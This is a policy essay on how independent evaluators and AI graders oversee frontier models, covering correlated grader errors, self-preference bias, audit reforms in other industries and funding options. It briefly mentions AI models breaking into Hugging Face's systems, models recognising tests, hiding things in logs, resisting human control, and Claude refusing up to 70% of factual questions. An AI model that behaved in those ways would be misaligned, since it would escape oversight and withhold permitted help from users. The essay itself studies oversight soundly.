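Hardly anyone can afford to have people read 30,000 conversations, so evaluators and companies use AI models, called graders here, to read logs and mark answers. If a company and its outside evaluator use the same grader, the evaluator's review may repeat the company's mistakes. METR, for example, uses the companies' models for free, which is a kind of income and may also mean that it shares a tool with them.

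Wan and colleagues used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to look for documents about six companies, including Anthropic. The agent found information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 questions per company. But it also missed things they had found and returned irrelevant material, so people reviewed everything it retrieved. They could reject a bad document, but they could not notice one that neither they nor Claude had found. Running another company's model on the same search would have been a cheap extra check.

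Using a different company's model gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to almost every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

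A grader that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI graders mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, both models scored lower and the Llama model did better, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

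Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent graders a panel is really worth. If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli gave 1,000 language questions to nine models from seven makers and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The panel did no better than its best model, apart from a negligible gain on one of three sets of questions.

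Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 combinations of models and settings was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any single member. The correlation was 0.53 between graders from the same family of models and 0.34 between graders from different families. At these correlations, a panel from one family could never equal more than 1.9 independent votes, however many graders it had, while a panel from many families could equal up to 2.9.

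Using a grader with a very different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a cheap grader that chooses among fixed answers and writes no explanation. On the errors Jev made most confidently, models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

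These studies mostly used exam questions, short texts, essays and product labels. The correlations could be lower or higher when the task is to detect an AI agent hiding something in a long log.

### Graders that favour their own family

A grader may also prefer answers from its own family of models. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may be better. The solution is to have graders from different families score the same answers.

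*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI graders favour answers from their own model family, using four families of open-weight models and 9,312 judgements. No grader assessed its own answers, so the same-family answers came from other models in its family. With the answers held fixed, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, about 7.6 percentage points, and the average across all four families was 6.7. A simpler comparison made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased because Qwen's answers were better. Familiar wording may explain much of the bias, since graders found text from their own family much easier to predict.

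Newer models have the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was nearly three places. The names were hidden, and revealing them made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding names does not eliminate it. Doctors had not finished their own review, so it isn't yet clear which rankings were more accurate.

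The bias doesn't always change the result. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, changing the grader altered the comparison between models no more than repeating the test did. A bias of a few points matters most when two models are close together or when a model is close to a safety threshold. An evaluator who reports a result this close should name the model that graded it.

### Remedies and what they cost

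Grading the answers again with another company's model is the cheapest remedy. Rao and Callison-Burch obtained about 5,000 judgements for roughly $2 to $20 per model at list prices. Given the correlations in *SynthAVE*, adding a second grader raises the number of effective votes from 1 to 1.3 if it comes from the same model family, and to 1.5 if it comes from a different one. That is well worth $20, but it falls short of the 2 effective votes that fully independent graders would provide. The same limit applies when companies test one another's models with AI graders.

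Checking a sample by hand takes more work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated marks with human judgements. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of 400 answers will measure its error rate to within about three percentage points. Checking the sample at five minutes an answer takes 33 hours, and more if two people mark each answer. Human markers also disagree. Two researchers who compared 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues reached the same verdict on only 266.

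A random sample will probably contain no cases of rare misconduct, so it is better to collect cases that people have already confirmed and count how many each grader finds. Suppose there are 50 such cases, and the company's grader and the evaluator's grader each miss five. If the misses were independent, both graders would miss about 1% of cases, but if four of the missed cases are the same, both miss 8%. Fifty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they provide a measurement of shared failures where the joint-miss calculation relied on a guess.

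Keeping test questions secret from a company protects against it training its models on them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator could write some tests without access to any particular model, and so without asking the company for anything. They expect tests developed by government institutes to be secure and independent but expensive. Once the questions are sent to a company's servers, they are no longer fully secret. An evaluator with 1,000 questions might use a new set of 200 in each of five assessments and publish each set afterwards so that others can judge its quality.

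None of these remedies solves the problem of models that recognise tests, which requires evidence from outside the tests, such as incidents and records of ordinary use. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity during the break-in by OpenAI's models without relying on a benchmark, a grader or a document from OpenAI. But incidents come to light only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices. Records of use can reveal problems earlier, and the AI company isn't always the only one that has them. A business that runs AI agents on its own systems can keep its own logs, and an evaluator could ask a random sample of such businesses to share them. Some would refuse for privacy reasons, and those with the most embarrassing logs might be the most likely to refuse, so the evaluator should publish how many declined.

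## What happened elsewhere when the inspected party chose and paid the inspector

AI companies usually choose which outside evaluators to admit, and nobody has measured how much this changes what the evaluators report. Measuring it requires knowing what the evaluators should have found. That is easier in other industries, where inspected parties have often chosen and paid their inspectors for decades. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India.

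### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced private pollution audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

Each plant picked and paid its own auditor, though the other safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all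 the measurements.

The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, designed a new system with the regulator and tested it for two years on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

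1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat inspections are called backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

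Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of old-system plants, where the auditors did not expect them. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
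| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Approximate share of violations that auditors missed | 65% | 14% |

At the old-system plants, auditors reported that 7% of dust readings were over the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. A reading just under the limit was easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention. The last row of the table is the miss rate from the earlier calculations, which assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one. Under the new system, some false reporting continued, but auditors caught most violations instead of missing most of them.

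The new system achieved this by changing how the same firms reported, not by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. An evaluator's good record under one contract is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

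Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Plants probably cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few old-system plants with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

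### Which part did the work

The researchers made the first three changes together and added the accuracy bonus a year later at all the new-system plants, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. It may have been random assignment, since an honest auditor no longer risked losing customers. Auditors may instead have feared the backchecks, or had enough money to take the measurements.

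The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors were not randomly assigned.

The pollution that auditors reported at new-system plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect their pay. Audit firms that had recently had a surprise backcheck at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants. These findings suggest that both the bonus and the backchecks improved accuracy, but they are not conclusive, because the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus or design the experiment to isolate the effect of backchecks.

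The researchers raised the central pool themselves, so plants under the new system did not pay for their audits. When Gujarat reformed its rules in 2015, it kept random assignment but made the plants pay a fixed cost, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This is a sensible way to fund a permanent system, and a fixed fee that the plant cannot withhold should create little pressure on the auditor, but the experiment did not test it.

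India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment of auditors into national rules. It left audit fees to later guidelines, and under one rule an auditor's duties still include audits assigned by a project's owner. If owners can use those audits to meet their legal obligations, some of the old problem could return.

Random assignment also protects the auditor only while the people running it stay honest. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who did the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

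### Bond ratings, drug trials and factory audits

Evidence from other industries is mostly observational, so something other than payment may explain part of each difference.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P during that time. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average and the gap disappeared. The rise occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

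This is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. S&P may have been too harsh before, or issuers may have given it more information once they were its customers. An AI company might likewise share more with an evaluator it had chosen, which would be an advantage of letting companies choose.

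Changing who pays can also replace one conflict of interest with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors lean towards ratings that suit their clients' positions. An AI evaluator that depended on donations from the industry's opponents would have a similar problem.

In medicine, the manufacturer of a drug often pays for the trials that test it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 34% more often, and standard checks for poor methods did not explain the gap. Companies may sponsor the most promising drugs, which would account for some of it. A sponsor can also influence a trial before it begins by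 choosing a weak rival drug for the comparison.

Not every review finds a difference. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covers 67 trials of supplements in infant formula, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. This is weak evidence of no effect, because only 11 trials had a known source of funding outside industry, too few for a firmer conclusion. Industry-sponsored trials were still positive more often, as is usual, at 32 of 40 (80%) compared with seven of the 11 (64%).

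Factory audits come closest to separating the effect of who pays the inspector from the effect of who chooses the inspector. Many clothing and toy brands send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large firm. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did, a drop from 6.5 to 5.9 per audit. The comparison controls for lasting differences between factories, but nobody repeated the inspections, so the true number of violations is unknown.

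An 8% drop is far smaller than the effect in Gujarat, possibly because the brand nearly always decided who would pay and the supplier usually had little power to find a more lenient auditor. If so, letting the inspected party choose the inspector does more damage than having it pay. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it makes economic sense, since a fee pressures an auditor mainly when the payer can take its business elsewhere.

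Payment was only one of several influences on how many violations auditors reported. Teams reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did, and all-male teams reported fewer than mixed teams by about the same amount. Teams also reported 4% fewer when a member had audited the factory before. Changing only the payments would leave these other differences in place.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

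The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long delegated part of that work to manufacturers' employees. From 2009, Boeing had its own certification unit. Boeing paid its members, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

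A US House transportation committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that in 2013 Boeing staff had discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed with the idea. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

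FAA staff might have missed the problem even if they had done all the work themselves. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Boeing did not pay the officials who decided how much training airline pilots needed, but those officials still depended on Boeing's account of the software.

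Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and by strengthening their protections against interference. Congress did not end delegation, presumably because the FAA could not easily replace Boeing's engineers. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began alternating weeks in issuing the final certificates for some new aircraft, which lets the FAA compare Boeing's judgement with its own. A regulator with too few experts might learn more by regularly doing some of the work itself than by reading reports on all of it.

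### Accounting after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. In the opinion article *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues call the loyalty of outside auditors to the firms they examine an old problem and give Enron as an example.

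The main reform in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was to have a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspect a selection of each large audit firm's audits. The act also limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so, and companies still pay the firms that audit them.

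In 2013, the PCAOB inspected 50 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and found deficiencies in 23. KPMG later hired an official who had helped inspect it. KPMG has admitted the following facts from the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). Before leaving the PCAOB, the official copied confidential files, including a list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect in 2015. Within days of starting at KPMG, he was sharing the list with senior partners. He testified that one of them told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

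The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked its workpapers, the records that support an audit, for all but two of the audits on the list, and nobody appears to have changed any. In 2016, KPMG staff obtained the new list and revised some workpapers after the audit reports were issued. The firm's inspection results improved substantially. Prosecutors said that another former inspector, who had also moved to KPMG, got information about planned inspections from a colleague still at the PCAOB, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

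In 2017, the staff obtained the list again, but other people at KPMG found out and reported it to the firm's leaders before anyone could change the workpapers. The PCAOB was supposed to check the firm from outside, but people inside the firm exposed the leak. Internal checks can be very valuable, even at a company that has corrupted an external one.

KPMG paid $50 million to settle this case and a second one, in which its auditors had cheated on training exams (SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019)). Some of the exams were for training the SEC had ordered after an earlier failure. The PCAOB (2022) also fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved.

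In the criminal cases against six people, prosecutors treated the inspection plans as property under the wire fraud law. After a ruling in another case, they conceded that they had not proved the plans were property (King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023)). By March 2024, courts had vacated or dismissed all the convictions, although one defendant had already served eight months in prison.

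Congress added the PCAOB as an outside inspector because auditors depended on the companies they audited. The PCAOB's inspectors could come to depend on the auditors in a similar way, since KPMG could offer them jobs even though it did not pay them. A cooling-off period would have kept the first official from moving directly to KPMG, but it would not have stopped a serving inspector from sending a friend the list of audits to be inspected. Locking every workpaper before anyone chose which audits to inspect would have made a leaked list much less useful. An AI evaluator could take the same precaution by having an outsider store a copy of all of a company's logs before choosing which ones to examine.

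### When chosen inspectors do their job

If inspectors always gave way to the companies that chose and paid them, nobody would value their reports. Many do not give way, and the usual explanation is reputation. A rating agency or audit firm depends on the public's trust, so it should not risk that trust for one client's fee. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* presents a theoretical model in which reputation keeps credit ratings sound whether investors or issuers pay. It attributes distorted ratings more to regulators writing ratings into their rules than to who pays. That is plausible, because a company that needs a rating only to satisfy a rule has little reason to care whether the rating is accurate.

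Andersen's failure is hard to explain if concern for reputation keeps auditors honest. Enron's fees were roughly half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had strong reason to protect its name. It failed to do so and lost almost its entire business in 2002. One explanation is that the partners who dealt with Enron had much more to lose from upsetting it than the firm as a whole did. Reputation also encourages accuracy only if mistakes are discovered. In Gujarat's old audit market, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a better reputation could charge more, but false reports remained common because nobody was repeating the measurements.

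Some direct tests have found no effect of fees. In 2002, the accounting researchers DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied American companies in financial trouble, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the client might not survive. Auditors who earned higher fees were no less likely to give the warning. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that auditors simply sell their opinions to the highest-paying clients. But every auditor worked for a client that paid it, so the study compared only larger and smaller fees and cannot show what the same auditors would have reported if someone else had appointed them.

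The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example of self-inspection. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They pay for it, and its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and rate each plant about every two years. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with improving safety. Operators had a strong reason to correct one another, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

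The institute worked alongside a government regulator and sometimes relied on it. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to act, and senior executives left. Its peer reviewers could tell the owner what was wrong in more detail than a regulator might, but the owner took them much more seriously once the plant was closed.

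Like nuclear operators, AI companies have some stake in each other's safety, because a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they compete much more directly than nuclear operators did, since those operators mostly served separate regions at the time. A reviewer from a rival company might learn trade secrets or gain from a bad report. Peer review between AI companies would therefore need tighter limits on what reviewers could see and take away, which would make it less thorough.

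### What carries over to AI

The pressure on auditors in Gujarat was not specific to pollution, because an auditor who found too much could expect less work from that plant and perhaps from others. An AI evaluator that takes no fees can still lose its access to models, so refusing payment removes only part of the pressure. The result for auditors who worked under both systems also applies fairly directly to AI evaluation, because it concerns how people respond to the way they are chosen and paid.

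The remedy is harder to copy in AI because there are so few companies. Gujarat could assign auditors among hundreds of plants, so an auditor had little reason to court any particular one. If an evaluator were assigned one of six AI companies at random each year, it would have about a 60% chance of meeting its first company again within the next five years. Random assignment would still be valuable because it would stop a company from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but the evaluator would have some reason to stay on good terms with all six.

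The small number of companies also makes a similar experiment difficult. Suppose three of the six companies came under a new system, and evaluators reported more problems at each of them than at any of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even this result would have a one-in-20 chance of occurring by luck. Researchers could get more data by randomising individual assessments, but results from the same company would tend to be similar.

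Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant. The limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everybody knew where and how to measure it. There is no agreed figure for how often an AI model may deceive its users, or for how much evidence a company needs before it can call a risk low. Without a standard, an evaluator can be lenient by describing a worrying result in mild language. The result itself would be reported accurately, so a backcheck that repeated the test would find nothing wrong with the report.

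The correct answer may be unclear even when the test is clear. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator can similarly repeat a fixed set of hacking tasks if it gets the same version of the model. But if two evaluators disagree about whether a model has hidden aims, one may be careless, or both may have used reasonable but different methods. Paying them for agreement would be a mistake, since two evaluators who used the same flawed test would both collect the bonus.

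Duflo and colleagues, discussing earlier theoretical work, describe another way to test an inspector, which is to change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. The equivalent for AI would be to give evaluators some models with a deliberately planted fault and others without one. The testers would know which models had planted faults, so they could count how many the evaluators found and how many false alarms they raised. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low, but anyone could still use it to compare evaluators a company had chosen with evaluators it had not.

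## Choosing who appoints and pays evaluators

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay for the work, much as factories in Gujarat once chose and paid their auditors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic accepts that pooled or government funding would be better and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

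Four questions help compare this contract with the alternatives: who pays the evaluator, who picks it, who can dismiss it, and where dependence on the industry could return. The last question matters because a company that gives up one kind of influence may keep another. For example, it might stop paying its evaluator but help write the rules on who can be one.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks | Who can dismiss | Where the circle could return |
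|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | The company | The company | The company | Other business between the two |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors choose whom to fund, the company whom to admit | Either of them | Donors' shares in AI companies |
| Industry fund | Companies, voluntarily | The fund | The fund | Threats to stop contributing |
| Levy with random draw | Companies, by law | Chance, from an eligible list | A public body, for stated reasons | Lobbying over the rate and the list |
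| Government contract | Taxpayers | An agency | The agency | Industry influence on the agency |
| Rival companies | Each company | The companies | Either company | Mutual leniency |
| Licensed verifiers | The company | The company, from a licensed list | The company, or the state by revoking a licence | Competition for clients |
| Liability insurance | The company, through premiums | The insurer picks the inspector, the company picks the insurer | The insurer | Evidence from the company |

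### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

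Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

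Faculty does better on the test that Anthropic set out in October, under which evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has revenue of about $70 billion a year and could easily survive the loss of Anthropic's money. But Arthur Andersen could have survived the loss of Enron too, and it still gave in to its client. Accenture's size offers little protection if people there whose careers depend on selling Claude have any say over Faculty's budget or reports.

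A big customer can have advantages as an evaluator. Accenture installs AI for businesses and governments and would face angry clients if Claude misbehaved, so it has its own reasons to want Claude to be safe. It also knows how companies use these models in practice, which many evaluators don't. These advantages matter most for faults that clients would notice. A rare tendency to resist human control might never trouble a client, and publishing it would hurt the sales of everyone who had built a business on Claude.

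Anthropic could have improved the contract on its own, without waiting for a government to act or for other companies to join a pool. It could have put the five years' money into an irrevocable trust and let trustees it did not appoint choose the evaluators.

### Donors

METR takes no money from Anthropic, so Anthropic's two main embedded evaluators have different funders. This is better than having one funder for both, but Anthropic picked both evaluators and can end either one's access. Even when donations fund an evaluator, the company still chooses whom to admit, and several large donors have stakes in AI companies.

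A different objection, from Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, is that many evaluators share funders with the policy groups campaigning for compulsory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect asking for laws that would create work for their sister organisations. For example, Dan Hendrycks helped to draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support because of it.

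Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, and that government institutes or civil society groups hire and direct them. This would make it harder to dismiss an evaluator's findings as campaigning. But businesses want repeat contracts, so the arrangement works only if the body hiring them wants to hear bad news.

### A fund run by the industry

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts to the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors.

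An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set eligibility rules, approve a list of methods, and rotate assessors after a set period with one company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed that fund at first.

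A pooled fund breaks the link between one company's fee and one evaluator's report. If six companies contribute equally and one leaves, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator with a single client would lose all of it. But the companies can leave together, and they have similar interests in what the fund pays for. If they all prefer that it study cyberattacks by outsiders rather than their own management, they could put pressure on the fund without any of them complaining about a particular report.

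The list of approved methods would make reports easier to compare, but if it included a weak test, every evaluator the fund paid would depend on that test. To reduce this risk, the fund could set aside perhaps a fifth of its budget for methods that aren't on the list.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contribution, because two companies training equally dangerous models could owe very different amounts. A company that builds data centres counts them as capital spending, while one that rents the same computing power can count most of the cost as an operating expense.

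### What a compulsory levy would raise

A levy required by law deals with the threat to leave. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, a levy of 0.1% would raise:

$17 billion × 4 × 0.001 = $68 million a year

The levy would raise $68 million every year from one company, close to the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised from all its donors in six months. Assuming an experienced evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, $68 million would pay for 136 people, compared with METR's current staff of about 35.

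Anthropic's share of the Accenture investment comes to at least $200 million a year on average, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the same rate. Anthropic has already volunteered to spend about three times what the levy would cost it, so the expense can't be a serious objection to the levy, at least for Anthropic. But the company would no longer choose its evaluator under the levy.

Revenue is an imperfect basis too. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so the same levy would have raised only $5.6 million a year. A fund that hired 136 people in a good year might have to dismiss most of them in a bad one, unless it kept a reserve. A company could also develop a dangerous model before it sold anything. A 0.1% levy on Google's total revenue would raise roughly $400 million a year, mostly from advertising, but a levy on AI revenue alone would give companies a reason to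 classify AI sales as something else. A minimum charge based on the computing power used in training would solve some of these problems, since a large training run is harder to relabel than a sale.

Listed companies in the United States already pay a compulsory fee, based on their market value, that funds most of the PCAOB's work. Drug companies have paid for much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviewing since 1992, but those fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years. The companies cannot refuse an individual bill, but they can bargain before each renewal, when the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. A levy on AI companies should therefore continue until a legislature votes to end it.

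### Government contracts

A government could choose evaluators itself and pay them from general taxation. The company would then have no part in the first three questions, and the government would need no new levy. METR already gets some of its money this way.

Governments have their own reasons to go easy on AI companies, since they buy the companies' models, want the investment, and compete with other countries that have AI companies. A new administration can also cancel a contract much more easily than it can repeal a law. But officials in a dispute with one company might instead use an evaluation to punish it. Contracts that last beyond the next election, and a published method that applies equally to every company, would reduce these risks.

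Another concern is whether government has enough expertise. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, told an audience in Washington that both parties want "common sense guardrails" but that there was little faith in government's ability to provide them alone, as MeriTalk reported. Fathom is not neutral, but there is a real shortage of officials who understand frontier models. That shortage is a stronger argument against having officials do the testing than against having them choose who does it, because a lottery like Gujarat's takes very little expertise to run.

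### Rival companies

The people best equipped to evaluate an AI company work for its competitors. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company published unfavorable findings about the other, and the tests required no donor or new institution.

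But the exercise covered only public models, and either company could cut off the other's access at any time. Around the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of use, although it said it would keep access open for safety tests. Paired companies also have a reason to be lenient, because each will be tested by the company it reports on. They could avoid this by testing in a ring, in which Anthropic tests OpenAI, OpenAI tests Google and Google tests Anthropic. Even then, Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a harsh report on OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, might benefit Google too.

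Rival AI companies are useful for finding faults that a third party can reproduce, such as a prompt that makes a model misbehave, because it then matters little who found them. Rivals are much less suitable for assessing whether a company's overall risk is acceptable, because that requires judgement and access to internal records that no company wants a competitor to read.

### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

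Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has spent years developing an idea she calls regulatory markets, at first with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve them. Every AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government supervises the regulators instead of the companies and revokes the licence of any that fails.

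Using private regulators is attractive because a legislature does not need to know how to test a model, and the tests can change without a new law. In American bills, these regulators are usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation and backed California's bill, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

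| Place | What the measure does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
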